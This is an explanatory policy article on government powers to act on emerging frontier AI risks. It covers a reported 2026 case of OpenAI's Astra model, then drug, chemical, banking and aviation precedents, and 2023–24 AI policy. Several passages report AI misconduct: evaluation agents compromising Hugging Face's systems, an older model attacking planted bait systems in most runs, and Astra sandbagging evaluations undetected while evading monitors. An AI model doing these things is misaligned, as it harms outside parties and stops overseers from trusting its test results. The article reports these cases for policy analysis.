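# Regulatory powers to act on emerging AI risks before incidents occur

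## What it means to act before an incident

Regulatory powers over emerging AI risks let a government respond to a danger in an AI system before it harms anyone. They apply mainly to frontier developers, the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A risk is emerging when there is already evidence of it, such as a test result or a near miss, but the feared harm has not happened. The developer usually sees that evidence first because it runs the model before anyone else can.

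On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this finding the day before, from a few days of internal tests. Critical is the level above High in OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, and the company had rated no earlier model above High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. Astra had harmed nobody, but OpenAI paused internal work on it that did not meet new security rules, and promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on testing it. OpenAI confirmed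 the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

What is a government allowed to do in those 27 days? The US administration knew of the delay because OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" it, according to a White House official cited in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Four days before the warning, the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or a starting date. Companies that had been briefed still did not know how long a review would take or who would carry it out. OpenAI had set the danger threshold itself, and it judged in the end that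 its safeguards were good enough for release.

### From a first sign to harm

Evidence of a danger can come from a test result, a near miss or an incident. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or broke into or disrupted something outside its developer's control. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did no harm, either through luck or because someone stopped it in time.

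The same behaviour can occur at each stage. For example, an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, might attack computers it isn't authorised to access. OpenAI has seen this in a test. It planted bait systems around a set of very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment, and its older model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attacked the bait in 56% of runs. If an agent escaped from a real test environment onto the internet and a monitor cut it off before it reached anyone's computer, that would be a near miss. An actual incident occurred in the summer of 2026, when agents running one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI built the bait test after this intrusion and modelled it on what had happened.

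Official definitions of an incident differ. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, defines an AI incident by its harm. The list in *Name it to tame it* covers injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights and of certain other legal protections, and damage to property, communities or the environment. Three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) focus on the agent's conduct instead. Their voluntary guidelines, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or security measures, whether or not those actions affect anyone outside the company. The guidelines define a near miss as an occurrence that stopped short of a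 control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

Under the US agencies' definition, an agent that escapes its test environment and damages nothing has caused a control incident, but it has caused none of the harms on the OECD's list. Someone who injures people with a chatbot's help has caused an OECD incident but not a US one, because the model did only what it was instructed to do. Where reporting is compulsory, the definition determines what a company must report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats how far a risk has materialised as one of seven basic choices in designing such a system. Britain has not yet made that choice for AI. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, a House of Commons committee in November 2026 listed the lack of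 mandatory reporting for incidents or near misses among ten weaknesses in the country's safeguards.

Governments that want to act on the early signs face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence dilemma. AI develops faster than anyone can gather evidence about its effects, so a government that acts early has to rely on weak evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) warns that this could entrench policies that do not work. But a government that waits for strong evidence may leave society exposed to harm in the meantime.

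On 7 August, OpenAI had preliminary results on Astra, which it reported with the words "cannot rule out". On 1 September, 25 days later, it had a firm finding from further testing, without anyone having come to harm. An official who wanted to intervene on 7 August would have had to rely on the preliminary results.

### Three powers

A power to demand information is legal authority to make a developer hand over documents, test results or answers. In August, it would have let an official demand the results behind OpenAI's announcement. It would also have let the official demand unannounced results from other developers, which is probably the more valuable use.

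A power to require access goes further and lets officials, or experts they appoint, test the model themselves. A power to restrict lets officials delay, limit, suspend or withdraw a model, or pause its training or the developer's internal use of it.

In practice, each of these depends on the one before. Officials cannot ask to test a model that nobody outside the company knows about, and without the developer's own results they will have trouble deciding what to test for. An order to hold back a model needs reasons that survive a challenge from the company's lawyers, and a regulator that has only the developer's account will struggle to find them unless that account is itself alarming. The Astra case is that exception. Where a developer admits a danger, a government with a power to restrict could act on the admission alone. Officials need access when the developer reports no danger and they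 have reason to doubt the report. They can doubt it without suspecting bad faith. Developers told the Commons committee that they would not release unsafe models, but SCL reports that the committee had evidence that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them.

The earlier powers are also much less effective without the later ones. A regulator that can only demand information may learn of a serious danger weeks before the public does and have no way to respond except persuasion and publicity.

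### How developers build, test and release a model

A frontier model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into a prediction of what should come next. In the first phase of training, the developer adjusts the weights using an enormous body of text and other data until the predictions are good. In a later phase, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. In some of these tasks the model operates real software, so it can do damage during training. Developers save copies of the weights throughout training, called checkpoints, and can test any of them.

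A model's hacking ability develops along with its general skill at writing code, without anyone programming it in, and its extent is unknown until someone measures it. OpenAI's Astra, for example, scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can produce working attacks on known software flaws. The result was hard to interpret because the training data might have included material about those flaws. OpenAI therefore assembled 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on these as well, and in the process found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying machine, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system starting from an ordinary user's rights.

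A good test result can be misleading. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade their monitors. The company found less misbehaviour overall than with the older model, but a regulator who receives a reassuring score still has grounds to ask how the developer obtained it.

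After testing a model, a company's staff use it internally for programming and research before it is released. During this period, the model may have access to valuable systems, including those used to train the company's next model. A rule that applies only at public release does not cover this period. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, therefore lists controls on internal deployment and training as a separate gap from safety evidence before release.

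The table lists the points at which a regulator with the necessary powers could step in, alongside what OpenAI did voluntarily, as described in *Path to Astra* and the company's two other announcements.

| Stage | What a regulator could do | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Require notice of a large training run; set rules for containment; pause the run | Paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion; held back a larger run until 28 August |
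| Testing | Demand the results; run its own tests | Isolated the test environments; promised to work with government agencies on tests |
| Internal use | Require a check before staff use the model; limit what the model can reach | Made a test of the model's behaviour a condition of internal use; monitored all its work as an agent |
| Release | Delay it; attach conditions; decide who gets which abilities | Delayed parts of the release; kept advanced hacking work for a small group of testers at first |
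| After release | Order stronger filters; suspend the service | Ran monitors that stop a task when it looks unauthorised |

The last row assumes that the developer still controls the model. OpenAI controls Astra because it keeps the weights on servers it manages and gives users access over the internet. It can add a filter, close an account or switch the model off, and a government with the power to restrict could order it to do any of these.

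Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. This is called open-weight release, and it cannot be undone because every copy runs on a machine outside the developer's control and each owner can make more copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that safeguards on such models are easier to remove and that people can use them where nobody is monitoring. An order to withdraw the model could make the developer and the large hosting sites take it down, but it would not remove the copies already on private disks. A power to restrict open weights is therefore most useful before publication. Theft has much the same effect as publication, which helps to explain why OpenAI's precautions for Astra included encryption and stronger protection of the weights.

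### The public bodies

Four bodies recur in the disputes over these powers, and they differ greatly in what they may compel.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, tests frontier models before release and has found dozens of vulnerabilities in them, but it has no regulatory role. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. When Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned Parliament at the end of November 2026 that AI was nearing a dangerous tipping point, he was still "offering" the companies the institute's expertise, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

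Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department. It also tests models by agreement and has no power of its own to compel anything. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that a recent executive order had directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The center receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

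Its position is also less settled. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A fuller version of the same story, América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, adds that the center has no permanent director and that in August members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports on certain AI systems. The halt in publication is serious because the center has no legal powers and much of its influence comes from what it publishes.

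The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It is the only one of the four that can draw on all three powers, because the Commission may demand information, evaluate a model and restrict it. Its enforcement powers date from 2 August 2026, according to BISI's briefing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a 2025 state law, requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also send the office summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The office cannot order a developer to hold a model back. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma, because it lets companies design their own precautions but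 makes them disclose the evidence behind those precautions, which gives later lawmakers more evidence to work from.

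## Before AI: how regulators of drugs, chemicals, banks and aircraft came to act before harm

Regulators in other industries have held all three powers for decades. A government could instead let victims sue after they are harmed, since the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to be careful. The case for acting early therefore depends on the situations in which lawsuits are inadequate.

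### When lawsuits are not enough

The standard comparison of liability and safety regulation is economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), published in the Journal of Legal Studies in 1984. Shavell named four factors that decide between the two: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

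In the simplest case, lawsuits work very well at getting companies to take precautions. Suppose a company spends x on precautions, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm an accident would do. Society wants x + p(x)h to be as low as possible. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes faces the same total, so it adds precautions until another dollar would reduce expected harm by less than a dollar. As Shavell explains in *Liability for Accidents* (2008), a court that applies this rule, called strict liability, needs to observe only the harm, so no official has to work out which precautions were worth taking.

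The argument fails when the company cannot pay. Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets runs a project with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, so society would benefit from a precaution that removes the risk for $100 million. But the company can lose at most its $1 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million, and it has no financial reason to spend ten times that on safety. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which concerns frontier AI, cites strong evidence of this effect from studies of environmental liability. It also describes compulsory insurance as a partial remedy, because risk-based premiums make the company pay for expected harm in advance. However, the insurer must be able to estimate the risk, and a new hazard has no history of claims.

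A company may also escape a lawsuit. An illness can take decades to appear, and by then nobody may be able to show whose chemical caused it. If a company expects to pay for only one in four of the harms it causes, a court can in theory restore its incentive to prevent harm by multiplying the damages by four. But larger damages make it more likely that the company cannot pay.

Both of these problems favour regulation, but administrative cost usually favours lawsuits. Courts spend money only after harm has occurred, while regulators have to check many companies that would never have hurt anyone. This advantage is reduced because lawsuits are expensive when they do happen. Shavell cites estimates of a dollar or more in costs for every dollar that reaches a victim.

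Officials' limited knowledge complicates the case for regulating AI early. A frontier developer knows far more about its unreleased model than any official does, and an official who understands a risk less well than the company will forbid some harmless things and permit some dangerous ones. Where companies know more, Shavell's analysis favours letting them choose their own precautions and holding them liable if they choose badly.

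The standard way to narrow the gap in knowledge between a regulator and a company is a law requiring the company to report what it finds. Test results are easy to send to a regulator, but an engineer's judgement about which safeguard would work, and at what cost, is much harder to put in a report.

Compulsory reporting can also lead companies to investigate product risks less, because they can no longer keep bad results to themselves, as Polinsky and Shavell showed in a 2012 paper. Regulators may therefore need to require testing as well as reporting.

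Governments can use both lawsuits and regulation to reduce risk. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that neither alone reduces risk as much as it should, because regulators lack knowledge and companies may escape suit or be unable to pay. Abelkop (2014), in *Tort Law as an Environmental Policy Instrument*, calls the two complements and gives hazardous waste as an example. One US statute controls the waste from production to disposal, and another makes those responsible pay for contamination afterwards.

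### Collingridge's dilemma

Shavell's factors describe what each side knows at a given moment, but people learn about a technology largely by using it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the dilemma this creates in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, in a passage quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). By the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow.

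*Social Control of Technological Risks* gives a political reason for the loss of control. People and institutions arrange their affairs around a technology, and those with an interest in keeping it obstruct later attempts to restrain it. This adds to the evidence dilemma, because a government that waits for better evidence may no longer be able to do much with it when it arrives.

Collingridge advised favoring choices that remain easy to correct. A regulator can also try to get evidence sooner. Drug approval does both, since a company must test a new drug on a small number of people before it can sell it to the public.

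### Drugs: no sale without approval

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug must first prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective. Until then, the FDA can keep the drug off the market without any sign that it is dangerous.

The FDA had no power to review new drugs before they were sold when the S. E. Massengill Company began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid antibacterial medicine, in 1937. The company dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and did not test the mixture for toxicity. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. No law required a safety test, and the FDA could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that they contained alcohol. The following year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. A company could start selling after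 60 days unless the FDA objected.

Thalidomide nearly reached the US market under the 60-day limit on FDA review. Richardson-Merrell applied in September 1960 to sell the sedative, which was already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety evidence thin and declared the application incomplete, so the 60 days restarted each time the company resubmitted it. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the British Medical Journal about nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug for months, and she asked for more data, including evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. In November 1961 doctors in Germany linked the drug to severe birth defects, which eventually affected more than 10,000 children worldwide. The United States had fewer than 20 known cases, most of them from samples the company had given doctors as "investigational" supplies.

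Kelsey's decision is probably the best historical example of acting on an emerging risk. She had no evidence that the drug caused birth defects, but the law let her hold it back because of a different side effect and a poor application. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to show that a drug was effective as well as safe.

Disclosure now begins long before an application for sale. A company must send its laboratory and animal results to the FDA and wait 30 days before testing a drug on people, and the agency can halt a trial at any stage. During trials, the company has 15 days to report a suspected reaction that is serious and unexpected, or seven if it is fatal or life-threatening. The FDA aims to decide on the final application within ten months in a standard case and six in an urgent one, counted for most new substances from the end of an initial filing period.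 Philipson, Sun and Goldman point out in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* that regulation continues after approval through a system for reporting adverse events, and that companies can still face lawsuits.

The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had reduced the number of new drugs from more than 40 a year to about 16, and that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on their drug purchases. His critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962. The number of new drugs also fell in Britain, which had not passed the same law, although it fell by less.

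In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to hire reviewers, and approvals became much faster. Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and two co-authors estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved patients the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper bound for the years lost through drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe was 56,000. This suggests that patients had lost more years of life to the old delays than they did to faster approval.

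Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008 that drugs the FDA had approved just before its new deadlines were more likely than others to run into serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. Whatever the exact numbers, a count of life-years gained from faster approval does not show whether reviewers under a deadline miss problems they would otherwise have caught.

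### Chemicals: a duty to report what the company learns

The closest precedent for making AI developers disclose dangerous test results is section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, a 1976 US law. A company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) when it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. This duty applies even if nobody has been hurt. The company must report "immediately", which the EPA's current guidance interprets as within 30 days, or 24 hours for emergency contamination.

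The duty to report covers only what a company learns. The 1976 act did not generally require companies to test a chemical before making it, so a company that ran no studies had little to report. Companies also failed to report studies they had. In 1991 the EPA offered reduced, capped penalties to companies that searched their files and submitted what they should already have reported, and it received more than 10,000 submissions.

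DuPont's handling of PFOA shows how long a company can keep what it knows about a chemical's risks to itself. DuPont used PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981 it obtained evidence that the chemical had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus, and it later found PFOA in local drinking water. The EPA learned of these findings in 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained company documents while suing DuPont on behalf of a farmer whose cattle were dying.

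In 2005 DuPont settled the EPA's case, without admitting liability, by agreeing to a $10.25 million fine and $6.25 million for environmental projects. The EPA called the fine the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under a federal environmental law, but the whole $16.5 million settlement was less than 1% of DuPont's profit that year, which was about $2 billion. A penalty of that size, two decades later, is a weak deterrent for a company deciding whether to report a profitable chemical. In 2017 DuPont and its spin-off Chemours agreed to pay about $671 million to settle thousands of lawsuits over PFOA.

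A lawsuit had therefore uncovered what the reporting duty was supposed to reveal, and lawsuits also imposed by far the larger cost. This supports using both reporting duties and lawsuits. It does not show that lawsuits alone would have been enough, because Bilott's client sued only after his animals had started to die.

Even when the EPA had information, it struggled to use it. To restrict a chemical already on the market, it had to show that the risk was unreasonable and that it had chosen the least burdensome way to control it. After about ten years of work, the agency banned most uses of asbestos in 1989. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991, partly because the EPA had not adequately considered less burdensome options. For PFOA, the agency relied on a voluntary programme, announced in 2006, under which eight companies agreed to work towards eliminating the chemical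 by 2015. Congress removed the "least burdensome" test in 2016.

### Banks: examiners inside and consequences fixed in advance

Federal examiners can inspect a bank without first suspecting a problem. Congress provided for these examiners in the same 1863 law that created national banks. Today teams of examiners work with the largest banks all year and can ask for internal records, risk models and board minutes. Every bank also files a detailed financial report each quarter, generally within 30 days.

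Working so closely with a company can make an examiner too sympathetic to it. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. Employees told him about excessive deference to banks, and one said examiners could start taking the bank's side within weeks of arriving. Evaluators placed inside AI companies, as some have proposed, would face the same risk.

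In the 1980s, regulators of American savings institutions knew that many were insolvent but often let them stay open, hoping they would recover. The owners had no equity left to lose, so some gambled with government-insured deposits. This was Shavell's judgment-proof problem on a national scale, and it contributed to a crisis that cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

Congress responded in 1991 with rules called prompt corrective action, which give regulators less freedom to wait when a bank runs low on capital, the owners' money that absorbs its losses. A bank whose capital falls below the required minimum has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring it, and the law limits the bank's growth and its payments to shareholders. If the bank's tangible equity drops to 2% of total assets or less, the regulator must generally close the bank or take control of it within 90 days, unless the regulator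 documents why another course would be better.

The rule has dealt better with regulators' hesitation than with late information. A bank's capital falls only after the bank has recognised its losses. In a 2011 report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the banks that went through prompt corrective action for lack of capital after 2007 and then failed. It found that all of them had cost the deposit insurance fund money.

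Silicon Valley Bank never reached the trigger, because on paper it had ample capital until the week it failed in March 2023. That week, depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. According to the Federal Reserve's review, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had seen serious weaknesses in its risk management but had not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough.

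### Aircraft: confidential near misses and delegated approval

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake near the same place and narrowly avoided hitting the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning other airlines' pilots.

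In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a scheme for pilots, controllers and others to report any unsafe event or condition. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the scheme in 1976. NASA removes the names from reports, looks for patterns and sends out alerts. The FAA normally waives the penalty for a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

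People have since submitted about two million reports. The scheme is good at finding hazards that nobody had thought to look for, but it cannot show how common they are, because reporting is voluntary. It also suits an industry with many thousands of pilots, where an anonymous report reveals little about who sent it. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so removing a name from a report might not hide its source.

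An aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy the FAA that a new design is safe before airlines can fly it, which took about five years for the Boeing 737 MAX. The manufacturer must also report certain dangerous failures within 24 hours of identifying them. But the FAA has too few engineers to check everything, and US law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's own employees. The case for delegating resembles Shavell's point about knowledge, since Boeing's engineers understood the aircraft best.

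The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically using data from a single sensor. Late in development, Boeing increased the amount the software could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Important FAA officials did not learn of the change. According to a 2020 investigation by the House transportation committee, Boeing also failed to tell the agency about a 2012 simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the responding Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure.

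In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading activated flight-control software on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA reminded pilots of an emergency procedure while Boeing worked on a correction. In December the agency estimated that without a correction the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the model three days later, after regulators in many other countries had done so.

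Delegation explains how the FAA approved a design it did not fully understand, but not why it did not ground the aircraft in the five months between the crashes, when it had clear authority to do so and its own estimate of the risk was alarming.

### Powers that followed disasters

Most of the powers described here were adopted after disasters. Congress required proof of drug safety after the poisonings of 1937, tightened the rules after thalidomide, and adopted prompt corrective action after the savings and loan crisis. The FAA began collecting reports of near misses after the crash near Dulles. Bank examination is the clearest exception. Congress could insist on it from the start because banks wanted the national charters it was offering.

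The disasters often helped pass proposals that already existed. Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill grew out of hearings on the industry's prices that began in 1959, and it was in trouble until newspapers reported Kelsey's story in July 1962. Because the bill did not originate with thalidomide, the resulting law is best known for requiring proof that a drug works, even though thalidomide did work as a sedative. The White House proposed a law on toxic chemicals in 1971, but Congress did not pass one until 1976, amid alarm over several cases of industrial contamination.

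Regulators that failed to prevent harm often had the legal authority to act. The FAA could have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after the first crash, and bank supervisors could have put more pressure on Silicon Valley Bank. Officials in both cases had evidence that something was wrong, but acting meant imposing a large, immediate cost to prevent a harm that might not have happened.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak. Kelsey could hold back thalidomide because the company had not shown that the drug was safe. The EPA had to justify its restrictions on asbestos, and it lost in court despite decades of evidence that asbestos causes fatal disease. Putting the burden on the company makes early action much easier, but it delays useful products. Patients who would have benefited from an earlier approval rarely know that they would have.

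Prompt corrective action is a compromise in which the government decides in advance what evidence will force it to act. This requires a reliable measure of danger. Bank capital has a long history as a measure and is calculated under detailed accounting rules, but it still showed the danger too late in 2008 and not at all in 2023.

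## 2023 to 2024: voluntary testing, the first compulsory reports and the veto of SB 1047

In the summer of 2023, no Western government had a regulatory power designed for frontier models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), published that July, proposed how to create one. Several of its 24 authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and most of the others came from universities and think tanks. The paper argued that frontier models needed their own rules because dangerous abilities can appear without warning, safeguards on a released model are unreliable, and models spread quickly. For example, when Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, users posted them on public websites within a week.

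Under the proposal, experts from industry, universities and civil society would write safety standards, which governments could later make binding. Regulators would use compulsory disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers to learn what developers were doing. A supervisory authority would enforce the standards by naming and fining companies that broke them and, in extreme cases, keeping those companies off the market.

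Those penalties all follow a breach. A licence would let the government act beforehand, as it does with drugs, because a developer would have to show that it met the standards before releasing a model widely. Anderljung and colleagues also considered requiring a licence to train a model, since thieves can steal a model, and the company's own staff use it, before its release. They pointed to experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate in the United States even for test flights.

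They also sketched how test results should determine what a developer may do. If tests found no severe danger but left real doubt, the developer might limit who could obtain the weights and monitor the model for, say, 12 months. If tests found a severe danger that no safeguard could reliably contain, the developer should not release the model and should consider deleting it. This scheme depends on good tests, and they admitted that the existing ones were at an early stage. They therefore reserved licensing for a time when evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and milder methods looked inadequate. They thought licensing could be excessive for the models of 2023.

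Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher who had given feedback on the paper, objected within days. In his essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, he argued that licensing would concentrate the technology in a few companies and governments, and that society would be safer if many people could study and use strong models. He wanted governments to regulate uses instead of development. Anderljung and colleagues had themselves warned that regulation can strengthen established companies. The disagreement is mostly about whether a widely available model helps defenders more than attackers, which nobody could measure in 2023.

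### Promises and patchy access

Governments began with voluntary commitments from companies. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to have new models tested before release, partly by outsiders, to share information about risks with governments, and to protect unreleased model weights. The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than the best then available. Eight more companies joined in September.

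In November 2023 the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in declaring that frontier AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. On the second day a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading developers that governments should help test the next generation of models before and after release. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned a government taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to do Britain's share of the testing. The agreement was not legally binding, and it did not settle how much access testers would get, how early, or what a developer should do if testers found something dangerous.

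Developers soon disagreed with the institute about these points. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that companies wanted to know more about the tests, including how long they would take. In April Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet given the institute pre-release access to their newest models, and that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have allowed anything close to this. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-release testing was a good idea but very hard to put into practice.

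Access then improved without any new law. Anthropic gave the British institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024. In August OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the American institute, which later became CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. By the end of the year the two institutes had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. So the early failures were at least partly the usual problems of a new organisation. They still left the public with no assurance about the models released in the meantime, and the institute could only complain when a company refused access.

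These individual agreements replaced the general promises of 2023 as the working basis for government testing, and they were voluntary too.

### Executive Order 14110: reports under a wartime law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 required the first compulsory reports. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute from 1950. It gives the president broad powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information from companies about what they can produce. A person who wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

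Section 4.2 of the order applied this power to any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public safety. Until the Commerce Department wrote a better technical definition, the reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations (additions and multiplications). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

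A common approximation for the amount of computation is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments in the training data. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, with 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. One of the largest models of 2024 was therefore at little more than a third of the threshold. The order was written for the next generation, and because it also covered planned training, a company could owe a report before the model existed.

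The company had to report its training plans, who held the weights, and how it protected the training and the weights from theft. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Until official testing guidance was ready, these included any results on whether the model made biological weapons easier to obtain, could find and exploit software flaws, or could copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

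This power let the government demand information, but not test a model or hold it back. Like the 1976 chemicals law, section 4.2 of the order required companies to report their test results but did not require them to run tests. Critics also questioned whether Congress had meant a law about defence production to support continuing oversight of commercial software, and no court settled the question.

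In January 2024 the White House said that the Commerce Department had begun using the act to compel reports. In September the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, which it never finalized. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. No compulsory federal reporting replaced it at the time, and the White House did not return to vetting frontier models until Executive Order 14409 in 2026.

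A president can issue an executive order like this in months, while Congress may take years to pass a statute. But the next president can revoke the order within a day, as Trump did before most of the models it was meant to cover existed.

### China's check before launch

China's government went further in one respect, by requiring some companies to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Article 17 of its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, applies this requirement to any company offering the public a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice that covers most general chatbots, and the filing has worked much like a licence. Baidu, for example, opened Ernie Bot to the general public at the end of August 2023, once it had approval.

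The tests mainly cover what a service says. A technical document of February 2024 lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the state. Others include discrimination, breaches of privacy and intellectual property, and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields. An assessor samples at least 1,000 answers, of which at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The limit on refusals stops a company from passing with a chatbot that declines to talk about anything political. The document mentions deception, self-replication and help with weapons only as longer-term risks that companies should watch.

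By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the national filing. The measures remain in force, and a national standard replaced the technical document on 1 November 2025.

China's rules put the burden of proof on the company, as American drug law does, and they show that a government can check hundreds of AI services before launch. They are much weaker evidence that a government could catch the dangers that concern the West. An assessor can judge whether an answer is politically acceptable by reading it, but finding out whether a model can break into a well-defended computer takes skilled testers and a lot of time. The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses internally without offering them to the public.

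### SB 1047: what California could have done before a catastrophe

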